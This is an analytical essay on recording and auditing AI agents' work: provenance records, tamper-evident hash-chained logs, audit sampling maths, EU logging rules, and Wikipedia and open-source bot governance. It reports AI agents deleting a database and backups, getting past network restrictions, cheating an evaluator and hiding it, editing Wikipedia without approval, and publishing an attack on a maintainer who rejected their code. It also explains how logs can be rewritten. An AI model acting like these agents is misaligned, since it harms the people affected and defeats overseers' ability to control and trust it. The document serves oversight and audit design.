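The first five lines introduce the invoice, the payment, the work of preparing the payment, the agent and the clerk. The next two record that this work used the second invoice and produced the second payment. The eighth line shows who or what did the work and the set of rules being followed, which PROV calls a plan.

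The last line records that the agent prepared this payment on the clerk's behalf. In PROV, the clerk keeps some responsibility for work he has delegated. A delegated token also names both, but it gives the agent permission in advance, while the PROV statement describes a particular thing the agent did. If the firm links both invoices to their purchase order in the same way, a simple search will find two payments for one order.

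PROV has no special term for a review, but the firm can record one as another activity that the manager carried out, using payment-2 and producing her decision. The same vocabulary works for all four classifications. If the clerk uses the agent as a tool, for example, the record associates the activity with him and lists the software as something he used. A firm can therefore reclassify the agent without redesigning its records.

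PROV does not check whether a statement is true or prevent later changes to it. Anyone who can edit the file can replace "invoice-agent" with "clerk".

### Hash chains

A hash chain makes such an edit detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, even a tiny change produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same string when the function is a good one. In a hash-chained log, each record includes the hash of the record before it. Here is an invented example with the hashes shortened:

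```
record 1   payment $1,200   previous=none   hash=a41f
record 2   payment $4,800   previous=a41f   hash=7c02
record 3   payment $350     previous=7c02   hash=e95b
```

Suppose somebody wants the duplicate to look smaller and changes $4,800 to $480:

1. The text of record 2 has changed, so its hash is no longer 7c02. Say it is now 19d3.
2. Record 3 still contains 7c02 as the hash of the record before it.
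3. Anyone who recalculates the hashes sees that 19d3 and 7c02 don't match, and that the problem begins at record 2.

To hide the edit, the culprit has to put 19d3 into record 3. That changes the hash of record 3, so they have to correct record 4 too, and so on to the end of the log. A person who controls the whole log can do this in seconds with a short program. They can also delete the most recent records, because the remaining chain is still consistent.

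The firm can prevent both by regularly giving the latest hash to someone outside its control. If the auditor receives e95b on the evening of the payment, they can detect any later rewriting of those three records, because the rewritten records will produce a different hash. Sending the hash reveals nothing about the firm's suppliers, since in practice nobody can work out the payments from it.

Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of a log from 0 to 3. People can change a level 0 log unnoticed. Nobody can delete or reorder entries in a level 1 log. A level 2 log has a hash chain, and a level 3 log also has digital signatures, which let an outsider verify it without relying on the system that produced it. An administrator who has the signing key can still rebuild a level 3 log and sign it again, so a copy of the hash outside the firm is useful at that level as well.

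### Why the agent must not control its own log

An agent that can edit its log can remove the evidence of its own errors, even without bad intentions. It may delete log entries when someone asks it to free up disk space, or follow an instruction in a malicious email to delete recent ones. The PocketOS agent deleted a live database and its backups, and could also have deleted any log it had access to.

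Agents have also hidden what they did. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got past network restrictions between May and July 2026, cheated an evaluator and tried to conceal it. Independent records of the unauthorised traffic were useful, even though the engineers who noticed some of it in May did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

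In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) calls an agent's report on itself useful but insufficient, because the report comes from the program being examined. He recommends separating the people and systems that run an agent from those that keep its records and those that audit it. If one administrator controls the agent, the log and the signing keys, the log is weaker evidence, however good its cryptography is.

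At the invoice firm, the payment system should write the payment log, and the agent should have no credentials for the place where the log is stored. The agent's owner should not be able to edit the log either, since she has to answer for what is in it. The agent may keep its own notes, which can help explain a strange decision, but an investigator should compare them with the payment system's log.

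A program that sits between an agent and the systems it uses can do the same for other actions. Nian and colleagues built one called Aegis. It intercepts each command before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person, and writes a signed and hash-chained record of the decision. In a trial, Aegis blocked all of the researchers' 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless commands. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each command, and less than 24 milliseconds in 99% of cases, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

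If the invoice agent needs ten commands for each of its 400 invoices, the delay comes to about 33 seconds a day, which is too little to justify not keeping records. The false alarms would be more of a nuisance, because at a rate of 1.2% somebody would have to deal with 48 of them a day. A firm could avoid this by recording every command and blocking only a few types.

The other tests in the paper are less directly relevant. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects found 617 security problems, most of them places where a tool accepts whatever the model sends it without checking. Nian and colleagues argue that software with such basic faults is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible, but the scan did not examine the records themselves. They also tested whether a statistical pattern hidden in the agents' word choices could show which agent wrote each part of a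 text when no log survived. Under good conditions, 82% to 87% of the text fragments were attributed correctly. When every agent's identifier was stripped out, correct identifications fell to between 21% and 25%, which is far too low to support a finding against anyone.

The researchers made all the tools they tested, and they have not yet fully audited a working system. The Aegis trial does show that detailed, protected records are technically feasible. It leaves open whether an auditor could reach sound conclusions from them, particularly about the chain of responsibility, which Aegis records only in part.

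### What a protected record proves

A log can be perfectly protected and still mislead people who expect too much of it. Brömme proposes that a firm should state, for each kind of evidence, what it supports, what has to be true for that to hold, and what it leaves open. His working paper presents a conceptual model that nobody has yet tested in practice, but the distinctions are useful. Applied to a memo from the invoice agent, they look like this:

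| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A hash of the memo | The memo on file is the one the firm originally stored | Whether the memo was correct |
| A copy of the hash outside the firm | The memo existed by a certain time | Exactly when the agent wrote it |
| The manager's digital signature | Someone with her key signed the memo | Whether she read it, and whether she had the authority to sign |
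| A recorded approval | She approved the memo under a particular version of the rules | Whether she understood the consequences |
| An entry in the log | The event passed through the logging system | Whether other events bypassed it |

The last row is the hardest to deal with, because an auditor cannot see from the log what is missing from it. Brömme suggests a simple measure of coverage:

C = M / N

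N is the number of events the log should contain, and M is the number of those it does contain. Suppose the firm now requires the manager to review every payment above $750, and the bank statement for March lists 2,000 such payments. If the log contains reviews for 1,900 of them, C is 0.95, and the firm has 100 payments to investigate.

The figure is worthless if N comes from the log, because the result would be 1,900 out of 1,900 and the missing reviews would not be counted. The bank statement works because neither the agent nor the manager produces it. Even a perfect score proves only that the log contains the expected events. If the agent also promised a supplier faster payment over a chat service that nobody had connected to the log, neither number would include it.

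### What the auditor tests

What an auditor tests depends on the classification, because each one relies on a different control.

| The firm treats the agent as | The control it claims | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| a tool | The firm approves software and changes to it, and people check their own work | Who approved the current version and settings, and whether colleagues checked the finished work where the rules required it |
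| an integration | The firm vets the supplier and limits the connection | The supplier's assurance reports, the list of who has access, and whether totals agree in both systems |
| a background workflow | The process has tested steps and limits | Whether the live configuration is the approved one, and what the process does with a planted duplicate |
| a participant | A person reviews each contribution | A sample of the reviews |

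For the background workflow, the auditor could submit an old invoice to a test copy of the system and see whether it pays. A single test proves less about an agent than about a fixed check, so COSO combines limits, records and repeated checks. In one of its examples, an AI agent that reconciles accounts may post an entry by itself only if its confidence exceeds a threshold the firm has validated. Any change to the threshold needs approval from several people, logged evidence and a fresh sample of results. COSO also calls for a full audit trail of the entries the agent posts by itself, and figures on how often staff reverse or override them.

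Calling the agent a participant does not determine how much evidence the auditor needs. COSO distinguishes controls that rely on an AI system's output from controls that do not. If the manager approves a posting after looking only at the agent's output, the control relies on the agent. The control does not rely on the agent if she repeats the matching herself, for every item or for a sample, and documents that she did so. Where a control over financial reporting relies on AI, COSO expects the firm to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control works.

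At the invoice firm, a manager who reads the agent's memo and clicks "accept" has reviewed the memo, but the memo will not mention an earlier invoice that the agent overlooked. The auditor then needs evidence about the agent as well as the manager. If the manager instead opens the invoice and searches for earlier ones, her check does not depend on the agent, and the firm can keep fewer records of how the agent reached its answer.

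Auditors have little guidance specific to agents. CalCPA, the association of Californian accountants, says older standards still largely govern AI in auditing. According to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026), many who wrote to the PCAOB about its priorities this spring wanted AI near the top of the list. The Institute of Internal Auditors has an AI Auditing Framework, and IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) announced practical tools for applying it in August.

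One recent American rule does affect the invoice agent, although it is not about AI. Paragraph .10A, on audit evidence, covers electronic information that a company received from outside and then gives to its auditor, such as a supplier's invoice. The auditor must consider whether that information is reliable, including whether the company could have altered it. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to Audit Evidence amendments*, the paragraph applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, and the PCAOB (2025) has published examples of how to apply it. A firm whose agent extracts the sum and the supplier's name from each invoice should therefore keep the original file, since the extract cannot show what the supplier sent.

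The Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, warned in August that AI built into ordinary accounting systems is changing how work is reviewed and what the evidence looks like. CAQ (2026) calls it "invisible AI" because a company may not realise that the AI influences its accounts. Such a company will have classified the AI as a tool or an integration without deciding to. Deloitte advises management to agree early with its auditors on what will count as sufficient evidence. This is sensible because an auditor who discovers in December that a field was not recorded cannot recover the data for January.

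An AI system could carry out some of these tests. COSO suggests comparing the outputs of independent models, and Brömme's model includes an audit agent that checks records against the firm's policies. He treats its findings as claims that need evidence, because the audit agent can also be misconfigured or deceived. The agent should have separate keys and its own access to the records, and people should regularly check some of its findings against the original records.

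### A sample of 59 reviews

Suppose the firm requires the manager to open each invoice above $750, search for earlier invoices from the same supplier, and only then approve the payment. At 100 payments a day, that is about 25,000 reviews a year. Software can check whether each review has a name and a time. An auditor has to look more closely to judge whether the manager followed these steps, and can do that only for a sample.

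The auditor selects 59 payments at random from the bank statements and examines the record of each review. She counts a payment as a failure if the record does not show that the manager followed all the steps. If she finds no failures, she can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

The calculation starts by assuming the opposite, that the manager breaks the rule 5% of the time. Each review that the auditor picks then has a 0.95 chance of being sound, and the chance that all 59 are sound is

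0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

or slightly under 5%. A failure rate above 5% would make a clean sample less likely still. So if the rate really were 5% or more, the auditor would have had less than one chance in twenty of seeing what she saw. With 58 reviews the chance would be 0.051, just too high, which is why the number is 59.

Stricter limits need many more reviews.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Reviews needed if none fails |
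|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

A sample with no failures does not rule out a substantial number of faulty reviews. A failure rate of 4% would mean 1,000 faulty reviews a year, and an auditor who examined 59 reviews would have about a one in eleven chance of finding none of them. If she finds one failure among the 59, she can only conclude that the rate is below about 8%. To conclude that it is below 5%, she would need a sample of 93 with no more than one failure.

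The test also doesn't measure how good the reviews were. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers checking documents missed more than half of the planted errors, and their records would probably have looked fine. To measure quality, the auditor has to repeat some reviews herself or plant her own errors.

Without a record of each review, the auditor cannot run this test. If the firm treats the agent as a tool and keeps only the manager's signatures on the payment runs, the auditor has about 250 signatures a year, each covering 400 payments. She can sample 59 signatures and establish that the manager nearly always signs, but she can't tell from them which invoices the manager opened. She could interview the manager or watch her work for a morning, but that would only provide evidence of how the manager works when an auditor is in the room, not of what she did on the day of the duplicate.

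The source of a sample matters as much as its size. An auditor who picked 59 entries from the review log, instead of 59 payments from the bank statements, could not find a payment that nobody reviewed.

### The legal minimum

The law requires much less than the nine fields. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. Article 19 requires the provider of such a system, usually the company that develops it, to keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system.

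These articles are postponed along with the duties on human oversight, so none of them applies before 2 December 2027. As Brömme points out, they don't cover every agent, and an agent that only pays suppliers is normally outside the high-risk category.

For most high-risk systems, the Act describes what the logs must make possible but does not list the fields they must contain. For systems that identify people remotely, the logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. These are the only systems for which Article 12 expressly requires the logs to identify a reviewer.

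Six months would be too short for the invoice firm in any case. An annual audit may begin more than a year after a payment, and tax authorities commonly expect companies to keep invoices for several years. The agent's logs are not automatically part of those accounting records, so the firm could easily have a six-year-old invoice but no record of why it was paid.

Public bodies have less freedom to decide what counts as a record. US federal law defines a record by its content and its connection with an agency's business, whatever its form. A memo that documents a decision can therefore be a record whether an employee or an AI agent drafted it, and an agency cannot avoid the duty to keep it by calling the AI agent a tool.

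### Full records for tools as well?

Firms have good reason to keep participant-level records of every agent, including those they treat as tools, because a firm can reclassify an agent later but cannot recreate records it never made. Suppose the clerk was meant to check each payment as his own work, and the firm learns in June that he stopped in February. The agent in effect ran unsupervised for four months, and the firm has no record of what it did. Nian and colleagues similarly conclude that investigations in general can use only the evidence that survives.

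Storage is the weakest objection to richer logging. If the text and documents for each invoice take up one megabyte, 400 invoices a day come to about 100 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A coding agent that runs thousands of commands produces far more, and somebody also has to be able to find the important entries among the rest. NHI Mgmt Group lists this noise, storage and the spread of sensitive data as drawbacks of richer logging. It adds that there is no universal standard for how much of the prompts and outputs a firm must keep.

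Privacy is a more serious matter, because prompts and emails contain names, bank details and sometimes remarks about a person's health or debts. Under the EU's data protection rules, a firm may keep only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and only for as long as it needs them. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with keeping detailed audit records, and they leave the problem largely unsolved.

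Deletion is also awkward in a hash chain, because removing a record breaks the link to the next one. A firm can reduce the problem by storing personal details separately and putting only their hash into the chain. It can then delete the details without breaking the chain. It should add a long random value to the details before calculating each hash, and delete that value along with them. Otherwise someone could guess a short detail, such as a name, and check the guess against the hash.

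A full record of how a tool is used is also a record of the employee who uses it. A log of everything the clerk asks his drafting assistant would show when he started work, how often he needed help, and how many times he rewrote each letter. In some countries, the firm has to involve staff representatives before it introduces such monitoring. German works councils, for example, have a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Staff who dislike being watched may also do the same work with an AI service on their own phones, which leaves the firm with no record of it.

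Keeping records can hurt or help a firm in court. In an American lawsuit, the opposing party can usually demand relevant electronic records, including rejected drafts and careless remarks. But the same records might prove that a manager examined an invoice and had good reason to approve it, and a firm that kept no records would not have that evidence.

On balance, the case for full records is strong only for actions that have consequences. The invoice firm should record all nine fields whenever an agent pays, promises, deletes or discloses something, even if the firm regards the agent as a tool at that moment. If an assistant only helps the clerk word a letter, the firm needs to keep only the finished letter.

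The firm can keep different fields for different lengths of time. The actor, principal, action, approval, reviewer and outcome take up little space and contain few secrets, so they can stay with the invoice for as long as the firm keeps its accounts. The full prompts and emails are more sensitive, so the firm could restrict access to them until the audit for that year is complete, then delete most of them.

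A schedule that deletes records automatically needs an exception for disputes. If a supplier threatens to sue over a payment, American courts expect the firm to take reasonable steps to preserve the relevant records from then on, and can penalise it for failing to. Somebody at the firm therefore has to know about the automatic deletion and be able to stop it.

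## How Wikipedia and open-source projects classify non-human contributors

Firms rarely publish their agents' logs, but Wikipedia and most open-source projects publish their rules, almost every change, the account that made it and the arguments that followed. They have also worked with automated contributors for much longer than most offices have, so their records show how well the classifications work in practice.

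### How a program becomes a Wikipedia bot

Volunteers write Wikipedia, most edits appear on the site at once, and almost anyone can undo them. A program that edits without a person deciding on each change is a bot. Wikipedia's bot policy covers the English-language edition and takes a new bot through these steps:

1. The operator creates a separate account for the bot. Its name must show that it is automated, usually by ending in "Bot", and its page must identify the operator's own account.
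2. The operator files a request that states precisely what the bot will do and shows that other editors want it done.
3. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a body of technically experienced volunteers, normally allows a short trial. The operator checks the trial edits and repairs any mistakes, while other editors ask questions and comment.
4. The group approves or declines the task.
5. If it approves, a bureaucrat (an editor who can change the rights of accounts) gives the bot's account a "bot" flag.

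A bot's approval covers only a specific task. If a bot is approved to remove deleted categories from articles, its operator needs a new approval before it starts removing deleted files. Small fixes to an approved task don't need a new request.

The flag relaxes some technical limits on the account. It also hides the bot's edits by default from "recent changes", the running list of edits that volunteers check for mistakes and vandalism. Anyone can still find the edits in the page's history, under the bot's name, but people examine them individually less often than they examine a stranger's. The policy gives this lower scrutiny as one reason to set high standards before approval.

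Checking every bot edit by hand would be impractical. A bot may normally make up to 20 edits a minute without special permission. At that rate, it would make 28,800 in a day, and a volunteer who spent ten seconds on each would need 80 hours to check them.

A flagged bot is therefore a background workflow, even though it has the name and account of a participant. The community examined its process and then largely stopped checking its output. It can do this partly because the policy keeps bots away from work that needs judgement. For example, an unsupervised bot may not normally correct spelling, because nobody can foresee every case where an odd spelling is right. Editors have made exceptions for bots that undo vandalism, where they accept some false alarms. An AI agent would be useful mostly for the judgement work that the policy excludes.

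The operator remains responsible for the bot's edits. The operator must repair any damage the bot does and answer questions about it, and should not use the bot's account to reply. A bot can have an administrator's powers only if its operator is already an administrator, and it loses those powers if the operator does. Many bots have a stop button on their page that other people can use, and any administrator can block a bot that goes beyond its approval.

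Edits made with assisted-editing software follow different rules. The software might find common misspellings and suggest corrections, but the user decides whether to make each one.

| | Assisted edit | Flagged bot's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose name is in the page history? | The user's | The bot's |
| Who decides on each edit? | The user | Nobody |
| What did the community approve in advance? | Usually nothing | The task |
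| Do others see it in recent changes by default? | Yes | No |
| Who answers for mistakes? | The user | The operator |

Wikipedia's bot policy treats software as a tool when a person approves each edit, but that person can click "accept" 500 times without reading anything. The policy requires the editing to stop if it produces errors that an attentive person would not make, whether they come from a bot, a person with a script or an unaided person. In doubtful cases the Bot Approvals Group decides whether the user needs a bot account, which is more likely when editing is faster and involves less human input. A firm could apply the same test to a clerk who says that the invoice agent is just a tool.

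Some bots act when another editor tells them to. Under the policy, such an edit should preferably be made from that editor's own account. If it is made from the bot's account, the operator must make sure the bot reliably verifies who gave the instruction and the public record names them. The record then identifies both the bot and the editor, as a delegated token would.

### AI agents on Wikipedia in 2026

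All this assumes that the operator asks for approval. In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began to edit and create articles without approval. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account then said it was an AI agent built with Anthropic's Claude. On its user page it wrote, "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing of all content I add."

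That promise meant little because nobody could hold the agent to it. One editor silenced the agent by posting a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and another blocked its account. When the editor who had blocked it later asked what the account had been for, the agent replied at length and named a person as its operator. Someone posted the string again, but this time it failed. The agent posted a complaint about the editors' conduct and lost the right to edit even its own talk page.

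Editors could easily justify the block, because an administrator may block any automated account that lacks approval. Gizmodo reported that the agent's own blog called the block fair. Editors had more trouble establishing who was running the agent. According to the blog, the agent had been told to edit Wikipedia but had picked the articles itself and made its changes without a person's approval. An operator could have written or prompted that description. One editor searched the public history of the agent's code and found signs that the operator had changed the code between the two uses of the string, so a person had probably been paying some attention.

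The name the agent gave was also a problem, because Wikipedia strictly forbids editors to reveal each other's real identities. Nobody could be sure that the agent had named the right person, or that anyone had intended it to. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) later identified the operator as a technology executive. Under the bot policy, editors would have had a responsible account to contact from the first day.

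Some editors argued that the existing rules on bot-like editing were enough. Others replied that those rules rely on speed and volume, while an agent can edit at a human pace. The second group has the stronger argument on detection. TomWikiAssist was caught because of its prose and then admitted that it was an agent. An agent that wrote better and admitted nothing might have kept editing for months.

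Later that month, editors adopted a stricter guideline on AI-written text. Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026) reports that the old guideline only forbade using AI to write new articles from scratch, while the new one forbids using it "to generate or rewrite" articles but still allows translation and copy-editing. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* adds that editors may take AI suggestions for their own writing if they review them and the AI adds no content of its own. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, had agents in mind as well as people.

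The guideline leaves AI a small role as a tool. It also makes bot approval seem nearly impossible for an agent that writes articles, because the operator has to show that the task complies with the guidelines and that editors want it. Wikipedia cofounder Jimmy Wales suggests in AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says* that agents could alert editors to niche news that people would otherwise miss, but he says he would not let them edit directly. Such an agent would be closer to a participant than Wikipedia's approved bots are, since a person would consider each suggestion before anything changed.

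On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported edits that it believes came from OpenAI's agents. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) says that almost all were test edits in "sandboxes", pages set aside for practice, and that nobody had sought approval for them. The English-language policy allows a very small number of sandbox test edits without approval, so some of these might have been acceptable. That exception did not cover a few other edits, which changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently so that the agents could use it to fetch data from other sites.

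The Foundation also expressed concern about the work needed to investigate the activity and trace who was responsible. According to Khaleej Times' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI rogue agents made 'potentially malicious' edits* (2026), OpenAI said in a statement that it was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity. A register of approved bots helps people check the listed bots, but it contains no information about an agent whose operator never registered it, or perhaps did not know that it was editing.

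### The Linux kernel's signature

Developers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, submit changes called patches. Each patch carries a line beginning "Signed-off-by", in which a person certifies that they have the right to contribute the code under the project's licence.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line, on the ground that only humans can legally certify it. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check the licensing, sign off and take full responsibility. As first published, the rules also asked for a line to disclose the AI's help, so an invented patch might end like this:

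```
Assisted-by: ExampleAgent:model-4.2
Signed-off-by: Jane Developer
```

This treats the agent as a tool, but one that the user has to declare, unlike a spell-checker. The rules grew out of a late 2025 meeting of the kernel's maintainers, the developers who decide which patches to accept. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that they agreed on human accountability and disclosure, and that purely machine-generated patches were unwelcome. Sasha Levin, who wrote up the consensus, did not commit to enforcing it.

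By July the developers were arguing about how much to disclose. In *coding-assistants*, Christian Brauner (2026) proposed shortening the first line to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming the model gave software companies free advertising and reviewers little information. In an earlier draft, Brauner pointed out that reviewers would still know from the short version to look carefully. A rival patch, *Documentation*, would remove the disclosure rule and keep only the human's duties.

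Brauner is right that a reviewer gains little from the model's name, because the reviewer can read the code. The name is more useful after review. If a model turned out to repeat a subtle mistake, developers could search for its name and recheck those patches. With only the short tag, they would have to search through everything marked "LLM". An office has a stronger reason to record the model, since much of what its agent does leaves nothing as easy to inspect as a patch.

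The rival patch would rely entirely on the human signature, so it depends on how carefully people read before they sign. Paul Norman is not optimistic about people who submit AI-written code with no effort. In *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, about the software behind the OpenStreetMap website, Norman (2026) doubted that they would read a policy. He had also considered being stricter with proposals that fail the project's automatic tests, but found from the data that most of the AI-written ones pass, so the maintainer still has to find out whether anyone understood the proposal.

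### The matplotlib dispute

Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, requires a human who understands the code to vouch for each new contribution. In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make part of the library faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission. The agent's website identified it as an AI agent, and the project had reserved the task for human newcomers.

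In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh describes a post that then appeared on the agent's blog. It criticised him by name, accused him of gatekeeping, speculated about his motives and used his own record of contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite. An apology followed on the same blog.

The project could tell from public records which account had submitted the code, what the code did, who had refused it and why, and what the blog then published. Who ran the agent remained unknown, as did whether a person had asked for the post, edited it or read it before it went up. Shambaugh thought it likely that nobody had ordered it. Someone claiming to be the operator later contacted him anonymously and denied telling the agent to attack him, but an anonymous denial is weak evidence.

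The procedure kept the agent's code out of the library. The agent made a contribution under its own name, and a person with the authority to refuse it did so. The maintainers could block the agent, but they had no owner to ask for an explanation. When GitHub's own agent submits a change, the project at least knows which user asked for it and can discount that user's approval.

### What happened when projects adopted their first bot

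Shi and Gong's study covers more ordinary cases than the disputes that attract attention. They treat a visible, named bot as a participant, and they followed 2,991 GitHub projects for two years before and two years after each adopted its first bot, between 2016 and 2025. In 78% of the projects, the first bot did routine technical work, such as proposing dependency updates for people to consider. In another 20%, it helped decide what happened to contributions, for instance by merging those that met set conditions.

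They compared each project with itself before and after the bot became a regular presence.

| Measure | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| How far the same people kept contributing (0 to 1) | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Share of comments about bots or automation that name a particular bot | 3% | 11% |
| Chains of people overwriting each other's recent code, per contributor and active month | 0.64 | 0.23 |
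| How different the project is from similar ones (average distance) | 0.28 | 0.50 |

The projects had steadier groups of contributors and less conflict after they adopted the bot. The conflict measure fell by about 18% in the adoption month alone. Projects with more bot activity also had less conflict, but this link almost disappeared once Shi and Gong controlled for how steadily people contributed and how far they specialised. They conclude that a predictable bot may help people organise themselves, and that this self-organisation, rather than the bot's own work, reduces conflict.

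The study has no comparison group of projects without bots, and Shi and Gong claim only that the changes coincided with the bots' arrival. The timing counts against some other explanations. Projects that were maturing would be expected to change gradually, and a change to GitHub itself could not line up with adoption dates spread over ten years. But conflict had been rising before the bots arrived, and it might have fallen again without them. Maintainers who adopt a bot at a bad moment may also be reorganising the project in other ways that month.

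Two of the measures may also move because of how they are calculated. Shi and Gong excluded bots from their count of contributors, but not the people who respond to bots. If merging a bot's proposal counts as activity, a maintainer who does nothing else all month still counts as a returning contributor. The monthly conflict measure divides conflicts plus one by active people plus one, so it can fall just because more people are active. In a month with no conflict, it is 1/2 with one active person and 1/3 with two. Activity does seem to have risen around adoption. About 600 projects have no conflict rate for the year before, apparently because nobody was active in them, compared with about 120 for the year after.

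Shi and Gong also cite a study with a contrasting result on communication, which they regard as the most rigorous causal study to date. It found that code review bots reduced discussion between people, while changes went through faster. Both results could be true, since people who know each other's habits may need to say less.

Projects whose bots addressed particular people, rather than everyone, had fewer conflicts, which may interest a firm designing an agent's messages. This is weak evidence at best, because the difference mostly reflects which bot a project chose, as some products mention reviewers by name in their standard messages. None of the measures shows whether people reviewed the bots' work well.

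### From volunteers to a firm

Wikipedia can hide its bots' edits from the default list because a bad edit is easy to undo and thousands of strangers might notice it. The invoice firm has neither protection, since its supplier may be slow to return $4,800 and only a few employees can see the payment log. If the firm gives its agent a name and then stops looking at individual payments, as Wikipedia does with a flagged bot, it has to arrange for someone to sample them, because nobody will come across the duplicate by chance.

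A firm can do that more easily than a volunteer project can. It can pay an employee to examine 20 payments by Friday, whereas nobody can order a Wikipedia editor to check anything. It also issues its own agents' accounts, so it knows who is behind them, although it may not know who is behind an agent that writes to it on behalf of a supplier. But matplotlib's maintainer could refuse a contribution without worrying about his salary. An employee whose director has promised to double the firm's output with AI may find it harder to refuse, and outsiders can't object on her behalf if the record is private.

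Of Wikipedia's procedures, approving one task at a time after a trial transfers best. The invoice firm could let the agent prepare payments below $750 while the clerk checks each one before it goes out, and treat changes to suppliers' bank details as a separate task that needs its own request. Anyone in the accounts department should be able to stop the agent, as editors can with many bots. To set the length of the trial, the firm can use the auditor's calculation. If the agent prepares 299 payments without an error, the firm can conclude with 95% confidence that it gets fewer than 1% wrong. The agent would prepare that many in less than a day, but checking them at three minutes each would take the clerk about 15 hours.
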